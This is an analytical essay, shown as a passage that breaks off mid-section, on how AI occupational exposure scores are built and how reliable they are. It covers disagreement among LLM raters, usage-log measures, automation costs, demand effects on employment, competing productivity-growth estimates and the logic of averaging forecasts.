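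Raw agreement again overstates how consistent the raters are. Gemini and Claude had a kappa of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group Cohere Labs, reports that the largest disagreements concern supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Ratings of purely physical and purely verbal work are more stable.

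The rubric may cause some of the disagreement. It refers to the models then available through ChatGPT, which a rater from 2025 could take to mean the ChatGPT of early 2023 or the current one. It also allows only one label per task, although an LLM can speed up only some parts of a task such as solving problems.

Henseke and colleagues let their raters divide each answer among the labels, for example 30% no exposure and 70% direct exposure. Their paper, first posted in 2025 and since updated, uses nine models from three companies as raters. Each model rated 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups, and the researchers weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. The models ordered jobs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Changing the rubric made more difference than changing the model. When one of the models rated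 the activities again with the original rubric, which allows only one label per answer, its agreement with its earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models.

The levels still differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. The average scores differed much less, from 0.29 to 0.46, but a cut-off magnifies such differences. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.29 would put about 2% of jobs above 0.5, and an average of 0.46 would put about 34% there. As in the dispute over 47% and 9%, the share of jobs above a threshold is less stable than the average score.

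Henseke and colleagues also measured how much different changes to the procedure alter the ranking, on a scale where 1 means two sets of ratings order the activities identically. Running the same model again gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Rewording the prompt slightly gave 0.85, and swapping one OpenAI model for another gave 0.84. Swapping one Google model for another gave 0.75, about the same as switching to another company's model (0.76). Updating to a newer model from the same company may therefore change the ranking as much as switching companies.

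Instructions that the researcher did not write can also change a model's ratings. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far workers could hand tasks over to AI agents, used Claude through a command-line tool whose default instructions tell the model that it is a coding agent with tools. The mean rating was 1.64 with these instructions and 1.33 with a neutral one-line instruction.

Using several models helps only with errors that differ between models. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models' training texts probably include the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, so the ratings may partly repeat common opinion. Their scores correlate about as well with the human-rated version of the 2023 scores (0.76) as with the GPT-4-rated version (0.75), which makes it less likely that the models merely share a way of reading task descriptions that people don't. But people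 read those articles too, so the human and model ratings could still share an error.

### How the rater changes a regression

Economists use exposure scores in regressions that compare occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If employment did worse in the occupations with high scores, the coefficient on exposure is negative. Yin and colleagues ran the same regressions with each model's scores. Among individual workers, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. Across counties, the estimates ranged from significantly negative to positive but not statistically significant. Whether economists find an effect can therefore depend on which model's scores they use, but the data don't show that exposure creates jobs.

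Two raters' scores can give coefficients of different sizes even if they rank occupations in the same order. The coefficient measures the change in employment per unit of exposure, so if one rater's scores are half as far apart as another's, its coefficient will be twice as large. The sign can change only if the raters rank occupations differently. For example, Claude gives accountants a much higher score than Gemini does. If employment falls among accountants, that is evidence with Claude's scores that exposure reduces employment. With Gemini's scores, the same fall is weaker evidence for that conclusion, or even evidence against it.

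Two results from Henseke and colleagues show when this matters. The first is that after 2022, hourly pay in British occupations three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by 1.8% to 2.2% relative to pay in those a quarter of the way up, whichever of the nine models supplied the scores. The decline had started before ChatGPT, so it isn't clearly an effect of AI. The choice of model accounts for about 5% of the variance of the combined estimate.

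All nine models showed a relative fall in new job adverts for exposed occupations. The result depended on the choice of model once the researchers controlled for remote work, because jobs people can do from home may have followed a separate trend since the pandemic. With this control, seven models gave a significant positive coefficient and two gave a small negative one.

Exposure and the scope for home working have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so only about a third of the variation in exposure is left once the regression removes what they have in common. The models disagree about this remaining part, and their disagreement then accounts for 98% of the variance. A researcher who had used only GPT-4o would have reported no effect, but with most of the other models they would have reported a positive one.

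### Scores from usage logs

Exposure scores based on records of what people do with AI can still depend on rubric-based ratings. The best-known is "observed exposure", which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published at Anthropic in March 2026. Software matches each anonymised Claude conversation to an O\*NET task. A task counts only if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of it and its beta in the 2023 scores is at least 0.5. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely get a weight of 1, tasks on which Claude only assists get 0.5, and mixtures fall in between. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

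In a hypothetical job with four tasks of equal length, Claude does one task automatically for many firms and assists workers with another. An LLM could speed up the third task, but hardly anyone uses Claude for it, and the fourth is physical. The job's observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.375. If an LLM alone could halve the time for each of the first three tasks, the job's beta is 0.75.

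The gap between theoretical and observed exposure is usually wider in the real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, 75%, and 30% of US workers score zero. The task of authorising drug refills has a beta of 1 but did not appear in the data. Massenkoff and McCrory expect the gap to close as adoption spreads. Some of it may already have closed through the use of other companies' products, which Claude's logs don't record. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who rely on specialised legal services.

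Observed exposure also depends on the older ratings. Mouchel and colleagues show from the formula that a task rated E0 in 2023 scores zero however many people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid score of this kind cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. So far this rule excludes only 3% of Claude's use, the share that falls on tasks with a beta of zero. It would matter more if AI became useful for work that the 2023 raters had ruled out.

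The larger problem is that the conversations in the logs don't come from a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the users of AI platforms with the US workforce in *Who Uses AI?*. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its use by businesses. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. A score built from these logs therefore depends on which occupations use the product as well as on what AI can do for them.

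The errors in different logs are not independent, so they are less likely to cancel out when the logs are combined. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, for example, both attract people who work at computers. No platform measure that Yin and Ogut examined had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the workforce's mix of occupations. When they rebuilt the scores to match that mix and reran the employment regressions, the estimated effect shrank by 93% with Claude's data, to a level they could not distinguish from zero, and by 42% with Copilot's, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. Collecting more conversations would not remove the bias, because they would come from the same kinds of people. Edlich and Slok's count of 5.8 million workers in high-use occupations also comes from Claude's records, so it has the same weakness.

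Each log also has errors of its own. Scores from consumer chats and from business use of Claude gave employment estimates with opposite signs at every release that reported both, although the company, the models and the task ratings were the same. Estimates from consumer chats also varied with the date of the data. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure implies a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest release and 0.22 in the latest.

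Reweighting probably removes too much. Programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude is useful to them, and a measure of exposure should include that, but reweighting treats the whole overrepresentation as error. It also can't correct for differences within occupations, such as accountants who use Claude for emails but not for audits. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. This works only if differences within occupations bias the scores in the same direction as differences between occupations, which nobody can check with current data.

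### Agreement that comes from manual work

Two exposure scores can agree closely across the whole economy but hardly at all on office work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) presents an index of how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task repeatedly and receiving rewards for good results. The index covers 17,951 O\*NET tasks, rated using Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks that need a physical body, about 44% of the total, score zero. Gemini rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as whether software can verify the result and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply. A task's score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

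Across 894 occupations, this index has a correlation of 0.912 with beta from the 2023 scores. When the researchers kept only tasks that don't need a body, the correlation dropped to 0.379. The correlation with the human-rated version of beta dropped from 0.854 to −0.102.

Two indexes can be highly correlated across all occupations even if they disagree about desk jobs. Suppose half of all occupations are manual and score zero on both indexes. The other half are desk jobs, which average 50 on each index with a standard deviation of 10, and their scores on the two indexes are uncorrelated. The correlation across all occupations is still 0.93, because both indexes separate manual work from desk work.

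*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) similarly finds that scores built from judgements about tasks, including the 2023 ones, largely capture how much cognitive work an occupation involves. Almost any score is adequate for judging whether office clerks are more exposed than bricklayers, but the choice of score can change which office workers appear most exposed.

Musicians and chief executives score high on beta but low on the reinforcement-learning index, because it is hard to judge objectively whether they have done well. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on beta because they work little with text, but high on the reinforcement-learning index because instruments show at once whether their decisions were right. In a US dataset of about 94 million positions, 8.2 million are in occupations that score above the median on one index and below it on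 the other.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also had GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rate the tasks. The resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with Gemini's, much closer agreement than Yin and colleagues found. A detailed rubric that averages eight ratings probably helps the models agree. But these correlations include manual tasks, and the models agreed on whether a task needs a body in about 94% to 95% of cases, so they may well agree less about desk work.

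### Which AI each score describes

A score rated in 2023 and one rated in 2026 describe different technologies, even if both say "AI" or "LLM" in the title.

| Score | AI that it describes | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Models in ChatGPT in early 2023 (the GPT-3.5 family), and software that developers could build on them | People and an early GPT-4 |
| Yin and colleagues | The same, in the rubric's wording | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 |
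| Henseke and colleagues | Generative AI, with no fixed model | Nine models released from 2024 to 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude in actual use since late 2024, for tasks rated feasible in 2023 | Usage logs and the 2023 scores |
| Mouchel and colleagues | A 2026 agent that can browse the web and use office software, without special access to a firm's systems | Seven models with downloadable weights |
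| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | AI that developers could train by reinforcement learning, whether or not it exists yet | Gemini 3.8 Flash, checked with two other models |

The oldest scores in the table, from 2023, are still the most widely used. Lund and colleagues found them in studies from 2024, 2025 and 2026, including one of Denmark and one of Britain, both of which required translating American occupations into other classifications. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the best models had improved by 26% since the 2023 ratings, though that percentage can't be converted into a share of tasks. A forecast for 2030 that uses the 2023 scores describes what GPT-3.5 could do, unless it uses zeta, and even zeta depends on what the raters of 2023 could imagine people building.

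Progress should also move tasks from E2 to E1, because agents can now do some things alone that used to need added software. Consistent with this, Mouchel and colleagues found more exposed workers than the 2023 scores did when they counted only direct exposure. They found fewer at half credit, but that does not mean AI has become less capable. They adjusted the scores using data on Claude's usage, which lowers them because more than nine in ten of the matched tasks have no recorded use.

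Repeating the 2023 exercise with a newer model does not measure AI's progress, because both the rater and the date change. If GPT-5 gives higher exposure ratings than GPT-4 did, AI may have improved, or GPT-5 may apply the label E1 more readily. In Northwestern University's article, the researchers warn that re-running an old rubric with a new model systematically biases the new scores relative to the original ones. A newer model's training data also includes more about how people use AI, so its ratings may reflect adoption as well as capability.

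Isolating the effect of AI progress on the ratings would require keeping the raters fixed and changing only the AI they assess. This is difficult when the raters are commercial models, because companies update and withdraw them. Mouchel and colleagues use models with downloadable weights and give them dated news and research passages about what AI can do. Anyone could run the same models again a year later with newer passages, and the change in the scores would come from the new evidence about AI.

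## What lies between an exposed task and a lost job?

An exposure score covers only the first step from AI to a lost job. Once AI can do a task, it has to cost less than the worker who does it now, firms have to adopt it, and adoption has to save labour. Whether people then lose work depends on how much more customers buy at a lower price and on whether new tasks appear for people to do.

Frey and Osborne's 47%, Arntz and colleagues' 9%, the 2023 exposure scores and McKinsey's 57% of work hours all cover only the first step. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses an unusual rubric that covers several steps at once. It scores a task from 0 to 3 by how much of it employers could credibly take away from workers, so a task that suits AI still gets a low score if cost, reliability or workflow would keep people doing it. However, the scores rely on judgements about cost rather than calculations.

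### Cheaper than a worker

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of using computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera with trained software could in theory spot spoiled food, but it would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining it.

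The researchers applied the same reasoning to 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming. In a survey, they asked people who knew each task how accurate the work had to be. Then they estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy, including engineering, training data, computing and regular retraining over a five-year life. In their model, a firm automates a task only if the system costs less than the people it replaces. At 2024 prices, the tasks that met this condition accounted for 23% of the wages that firms pay for vision tasks.

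Most of the cost comes before the system does any work, so whether it is worth its cost depends heavily on scale. A system that is too expensive for one bakery could pay for itself if a supplier sold it to thousands of them.

The 23% covers only systems as good as the worker. A later paper from the same group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), models firms that can choose how accurate a system to buy. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive near perfection, so the cheapest choice is often a system that handles part of the task and leaves the rest to a person. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work worth about 11% of the pay for vision-exposed tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one provider serves the whole economy. The two studies use different models, so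 the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't show that automation has become less attractive.

Neither percentage applies directly to office work. A firm that rents a general-purpose language model pays little upfront, so where the standard model is good enough, the profitable share is probably well above 23%. Li and colleagues expect language models to follow similar cost curves when a task needs more accuracy than the standard model offers, but they calculated results only for vision.

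The cost of automation also falls over time, but perhaps too slowly to make much difference soon. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote both studies, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms.

### Adopted, and saving labour

Adoption rates depend on what counts as use. A survey cited by the Penn Wharton Budget Model found that 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. Official statistics and studies of firms from about that time put adoption at 5% to 15%, according to *Miracle or Myth?* by OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024). Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to draft an email counts as a user in a survey of workers, but often not in statistics about firms' main operations.

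Forecasts of AI adoption are based on how quickly earlier technologies spread. Penn Wharton's researchers found that 40% to 50% of workers typically use a new technology ten years after its mass-market launch. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that 30% to about 60% of firms in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany will use AI in core business functions by 2034. The low figure assumes that AI spreads like electricity, and the high figure assumes that it spreads like mobile phones. Edlich and Slok's 5.8 million workers and Anthropic's observed exposure are also measures of adoption, not of job losses.

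Adopting AI may or may not save labour. The experiments that most growth models use found large savings. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reviews three of them in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster, and professionals using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Customer service agents with an AI assistant were about 14% more productive, but the best fifth did not improve.

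Acemoglu points out that these experiments can't show displacement, because they gave every participant the task and nobody could reduce the number of people doing it. Savings are also harder to find in company accounts than in experiments. Fortune (2026) reports on Federal Reserve research in which executives described larger productivity gains than the researchers could detect in measures such as revenue. The researchers think the extra output may come later. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds a similar gap in national data. Output per hour has grown solidly in recent years, but total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with equipment and other resources as well as labour, has grown only modestly.

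### How demand decides the number of jobs

Suppose AI does save labour. The effect on employment then depends on how many more units customers buy when the price falls.

Employment equals labour per unit of output multiplied by the number of units sold. Let AI cut labour per unit by a fraction *x*, and let the price fall in step, so that both are (1 − *x*) times what they were. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is constant, sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, so they are multiplied by (1 − *x*)^(−*e*). Employment is therefore multiplied by

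(1 − *x*) × (1 − *x*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *x*)^(1 − *e*)

If AI cuts labour per unit by 30%, *x* is 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment is multiplied by 0.7^0.5, or 0.84, so it falls by about 16%. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is multiplied by 0.7^(−0.5), or 1.20, so it rises by about 20%. At an elasticity of 1, extra sales make up for the saved labour and employment stays the same. If customers buy the same amount whatever the price, employment falls by the full 30%.

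The rule assumes that labour is the only cost, that AI costs nothing, that firms pass on the whole saving to customers, that wages don't change and that the elasticity is the same at every price. It also leaves out new tasks.

The assumption about labour costs matters most. Acemoglu estimates that labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries that do exposed work. If other costs per unit stay the same, cutting labour by 30% lowers the price by only 16%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 30%, and employment falls by 9% (0.7 × 1.30 = 0.91) instead of rising by 20%. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2, so the simple rule overstates employment wherever labour is only part of the cost.

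The elasticity also differs between a firm and its industry. A firm that cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, so its elasticity is high and it may hire more people while the rivals lay people off. An industry can grow only if customers buy more of what it sells. Hiring at firms that use AI is therefore weak evidence about total employment.

Acemoglu makes the same point about programmers. If AI writes routine code, demand for programmers may rise or fall, depending partly on how much more software customers want. Richmond's 18% is unusual among the headline estimates of jobs at risk because it allows for this.

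### When tasks are linked

The rule takes *x* as given, but in most jobs the labour saved is not simply the sum of the savings on each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, all needed to finish the product. A firm can leave a step to a person, give the person AI help, or hand a run of neighbouring steps, called a chain, to AI.

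The time AI saves depends partly on the order of the steps it can do. In a made-up job with six ten-minute steps, a person spends eight minutes checking the work each time it returns from AI. If AI can do steps 1, 3 and 5, the worker saves 30 minutes but spends 24 on three checks, a gain of six minutes. If AI can do steps 1, 2 and 3, the worker needs only one check and gains 22 minutes. An exposure score would be 50% in both cases.

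A firm can save time even by giving AI a step that people do better. Suppose AI is good at steps 1, 2 and 4, but its work on step 3 needs five minutes of repair. Handing over only step 3 would lose time, since checking and repair take 13 minutes and doing it by hand takes ten. If a person does step 3 and AI does the rest, the work needs two checks and the firm saves 14 minutes. If AI does all four steps, the work needs one check and the firm saves 27 minutes (40 − 8 − 5).

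Demirer and colleagues find patterns like this in existing data on automation. A step is more likely to be done by AI if the steps next to it are too, and AI does more of the work where exposed steps are next to each other. They also show that gains rise unevenly as AI improves, so a better model may save a firm little until it can do a longer run of steps.

The tasks that AI can't do limit how much a worker can produce. If AI does seven of ten equally long tasks instantly, a worker can produce at most 3.3 times as much, because the other three still take as long as before. Those three tasks then make up all the remaining labour, and each extra sale requires more of it.

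Under the elasticity rule, near-complete and complete automation can therefore have opposite effects on employment. If the elasticity is 1.5 and AI cuts labour per unit by 99%, the formula predicts ten times as many workers. If AI cuts it by 100%, there are none. No real industry would follow the formula that far, because customers would eventually have enough of the product. But an occupation could still grow for years as AI takes over most of its tasks, and then collapse when AI takes over the last one.

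The effect on an occupation also depends on which of its tasks are automated. According to Li and colleagues, Autor and Thompson found that automating the less expert tasks raises wages and reduces the number of people in the occupation, while automating the expert tasks lowers wages and increases that number. Li and colleagues also cite research on firms by Hampole and others, which found that higher average exposure reduced demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it because workers moved to the remaining tasks. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore have opposite prospects.

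### New tasks

Automation has also created new work in the past, but this step has the least evidence. In Acemoglu's model, new tasks always raise wages, and they could raise productivity more than the savings from automating old tasks do. But he leaves useful new tasks out of his estimate. When asked where they will come from with generative AI, he said "I don't think we know those yet" (MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*). He also warns that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, will be harmful and will add to GDP without making anyone better off.

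Penn Wharton's researchers say their projections omit new products and tasks, among other things. Estimates that leave out new tasks can at most describe how much existing work AI will take over, so a forecaster who wants the net change in jobs has to add an assumption about new tasks.

### Four growth estimates from nearly the same data

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth follow the same steps up to the amount of labour saved, then convert that saving into productivity instead of jobs. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, although most start from the 2023 exposure scores and the same few experiments.

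Acemoglu's calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. He needs four numbers:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP.
- It will be profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of GDP.
- AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, the average of the writing and customer service experiments.
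- Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, and annual growth about 0.07 percentage points higher.

Estimates of labour productivity need converting to TFP before they can be compared with this one. When TFP rises, firms invest more, so output per worker eventually rises by more than TFP. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) uses a standard multiplier of 1.5, so dividing labour productivity growth by 1.5 gives TFP growth. Acemoglu multiplies by 1.75 to get from TFP to GDP. Dividing Penn Wharton's total for 2035 by ten gives an annual average.

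| Estimate for the US | Exposed share | Share where firms use AI | Cost saving on affected tasks | Extra TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | 23% | 14% of total cost | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | 40% of GDP | 23%, rising | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
| OECD 2024, low adoption | 2023 scores, by sector | 23% | 30% of total cost | 0.25 |
| OECD 2024, high adoption | 2023 scores with added software, by sector | 40% | 30% of total cost | 0.6 |
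| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of tasks | 50% | 23% of total cost | 0.68 |

Penn Wharton's estimate is about twice Acemoglu's, mainly because they interpreted one scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and all of it. For convenience, they scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu treated the scores as percentages and counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he dropped the middle group, which scored 0.5. Penn Wharton kept that group with a weight of 70%, the midpoint of its actual range, and gave the next group a weight of 95% instead of 75%. These changes raised the exposed share from 20% to 40%. Penn Wharton's interpretation is closer to the original definitions.

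The OECD economists' low estimate is nearly four times Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) list the inputs in slides also titled *Miracle or Myth?*. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive and count all of this as TFP, whereas Acemoglu multiplies his 27% by the labour share. This difference accounts for a factor of about 2.1. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from a broader measure of exposure and from supply chains, since cheaper software or legal advice also cuts costs for the firms that buy it. The OECD economists justify counting the whole gain as TFP by arguing that workers who finish sooner also use their computers and offices for less time. This is reasonable if the firm takes on more work in the same building, but not if it only cuts staff.

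Their later study of the G7 countries allows for faster adoption and estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the US and Britain, or about 0.3 to 0.9 points to TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) also puts the upper end for the US at 0.9 points.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and gets ten times his result. Its exposed share is 3 times his, its profitable share 2.2 times and its labour saving 1.5 times. (It also uses a labour share of 0.57, which it attributes to Acemoglu, though his published article has 0.535.) Multiplied together, these differences make up the whole gap, and exposure accounts for nearly half of it on a logarithmic scale. The exposed share, 60%, comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks. It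 isn't a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar. The lowest plausible value for each input gives 0.07, the same as Acemoglu's result, and the highest values give 1.24.

Three of these studies use the 23% to mean different things. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for vision tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu uses it as the share of all exposed tasks that firms will automate within ten years, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step". Penn Wharton uses it as the share that they will eventually automate, before allowing for growth. The OECD's low scenario also includes a 23%, but there it is the share of firms that will use AI in ten years if it spreads slowly.

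The inputs to these studies imply how much labour AI would save, though none of the studies forecasts employment. Acemoglu's imply 1.2% of all labour, measured by pay, over ten years (4.6% × 27%). Penn Wharton's starting values imply 2.3% once adoption is complete, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12% if the share of tasks is close to the share of pay. Even the 12% is about a quarter of Frey and Osborne's 47%. It isn't a forecast of job losses, because customers may buy more as prices fall and new tasks may appear, which could make the loss smaller or turn it into a gain.

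### Objections to the static accounting

Calculations like Acemoglu's multiply fixed shares by fixed savings. Aghion and Bunel object that AI is getting cheaper, so the profitable share can't stay at 23% for a decade. Using Svanberg and colleagues' scenarios, they estimate that it would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, as computing costs have. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, and that programming and data won't get cheaper at the same rate. Even if total costs fell by 10% a year, which he considers aggressive, the profitable share would be 30% and the gain over ten years about 0.9%.

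He is right that cheaper chips don't make the whole system cheaper at the same rate. But the objection is stronger for language models, which the cost study didn't cover and which many firms can use without building anything.

The inputs are also old. The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5 and a version of Copilot based on GPT-3, and the exposure scores date from 2023. Acemoglu describes his result as the effect of "the current suite of AI and computer vision advances", so the great improvement in AI since then doesn't make it wrong, but it isn't suitable as a forecast for the 2030s. Penn Wharton allows for progress by letting the savings grow from 25% to 40%, but over several decades.

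Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is more likely to be too high than too low, because experimenters tend to pick tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear right answer. He classified 73% of the exposed tasks, weighted by pay, as easy. For the hard ones he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half the gain in the customer service study, which brought the total down to 0.53%. He makes clear that the 7% is a guess, since hardly anyone had used AI for hard tasks when he wrote.

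He also expects adjustment to be slow, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. He cites work on earlier digital technologies that predicts at least twenty years of weak gains. Aghion and Bunel assume a similar delay but expect AI's gains in the next few years, because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity and machine learning took off in the 1990s. By comparing AI with the electricity and computer booms, they estimate that it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If the thirty years are counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022 instead, the gains would not arrive until the 2050s.

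Adding up the savings in each sector can also overstate the total. If AI makes legal services much cheaper but people buy little more of them, spending moves to sectors such as construction and personal care, where productivity grows slowly, and these make up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is the low-elasticity case applied to a whole sector. US manufacturers of computers and electronics raised their TFP by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, yet their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. In the OECD economists' scenario with very large gains in a few sectors, the effect reduces the total gain by a third.

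The most serious omission is AI's effect on research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, but technologies that change how people innovate can raise it for much longer. All four growth estimates treat AI's effect as temporary, like the light bulb's. Aghion and Bunel accept that their estimate may be too low because AI that helps to produce ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They add that discoveries still need testing. AI can suggest millions of new materials, for example, but someone has to make them in a laboratory to find out whether they work. They don't put a number on the effect, and they describe its timing as highly uncertain.

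## What does an average of these estimates tell us?

The average of 47% and 9% is 28%, but the true figure may not be near that. The comparison of the two methods suggested that 47% is too high and 9% too low, which would put the true figure between them but not necessarily near the middle.

The 47% and 9% estimates measure different things, so an error in one doesn't offset an error in the other. The 47% concerns jobs that machines could do entirely, and the 9% comes closer to jobs in which they could do at least 70% of the tasks. Every job in the first group also belongs in the second, so the first can't be larger. Yet the published figures imply that it is. Even if each job in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group had only a 70% chance of being fully automatable, about 33% of all US jobs would be fully automatable (0.7 × 47%), while only 9% would be mostly automatable. At least one figure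 must be far off, and averaging them to 28% hides the contradiction.

If machines could do all the tasks in 3% of jobs and at least 70% of the tasks in 30% of jobs, the 28% figure would be 2 points too low as an estimate of mostly automatable jobs and 25 points too high as an estimate of fully automatable ones.

If someone thinks the two studies are rival answers to one question and gives each an even chance of being right, 28% is her expected value for the share. She would still be certain that the real share was either 47% or 9%.

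### When averaging works

Averaging has a good record when everyone is estimating the same thing. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, opens with a 1906 competition to guess the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton visited. The average of 787 guesses was very close to the actual weight. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), a reprint of their 1969 paper, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

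There is a simple mathematical reason for this. If several estimates aim at one true value *y*, and their average is *m*, then

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (estimate − *y*)² − average of (estimate − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the estimates minus their variance. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives this by splitting each estimate's error into two parts, the difference between the average and the truth and the difference between the estimate and the average, then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because the estimates' differences from the average add up to zero. The result, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby, is exact for any set of numbers.

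If the truth is 20 and the estimates are 10 and 40, the squared errors are 100 and 400, with a mean of 250. The average estimate is 25, and both estimates are 15 away from it, so the spread (the mean squared distance from the average) is 225. The squared error of the average is 250 − 225 = 25, so the average is off by 5 points, less than either estimate.

The two estimates in this example lie on opposite sides of the truth, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls bracketing. The paper shows that when two estimates bracket the truth, their average must be closer to it than the estimates are on average. It also reports that people often don't believe this. Without bracketing, the average is off by exactly as many points as the estimates are on average.

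According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the formula guarantees only that the average does no worse than the mean individual error, so the average can still be worse than most of the individual estimates. Disagreement among the estimates helps only if it comes from errors that cancel. Suppose the truth is 12 and the estimates are 10, 12 and 14, so the average is exactly right. Adding a fourth estimate of 60 raises the spread from about 3 to 434 and moves the average to 24, which is further from the truth than three of the four estimates.

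Plain averages are also surprisingly hard to beat. More elaborate methods give extra weight to forecasts that were accurate in the past, which in theory should make them more accurate. But Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the first two decades of this research, found that simple methods did well against complex ones. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this the "forecast combination puzzle", according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination took third place for yearly data, according to Wang and colleagues. One explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) is that researchers must estimate the best weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can cancel out the gain from weighting. There are hardly any past outcomes from which to estimate weights for forecasts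 of AI's effect on jobs, so a plain average looks like the natural choice.

### The conditions for averaging

The ox guesses and the airline forecasts each had a single target quantity. Their errors also have to be at least partly independent, and the estimates must not share a systematic bias. The cost of breaking the last two conditions is easy to calculate. Suppose *n* estimates share a bias *b*, each also has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the random errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *r*. The expected squared error of their average is

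*b*² + *σ*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

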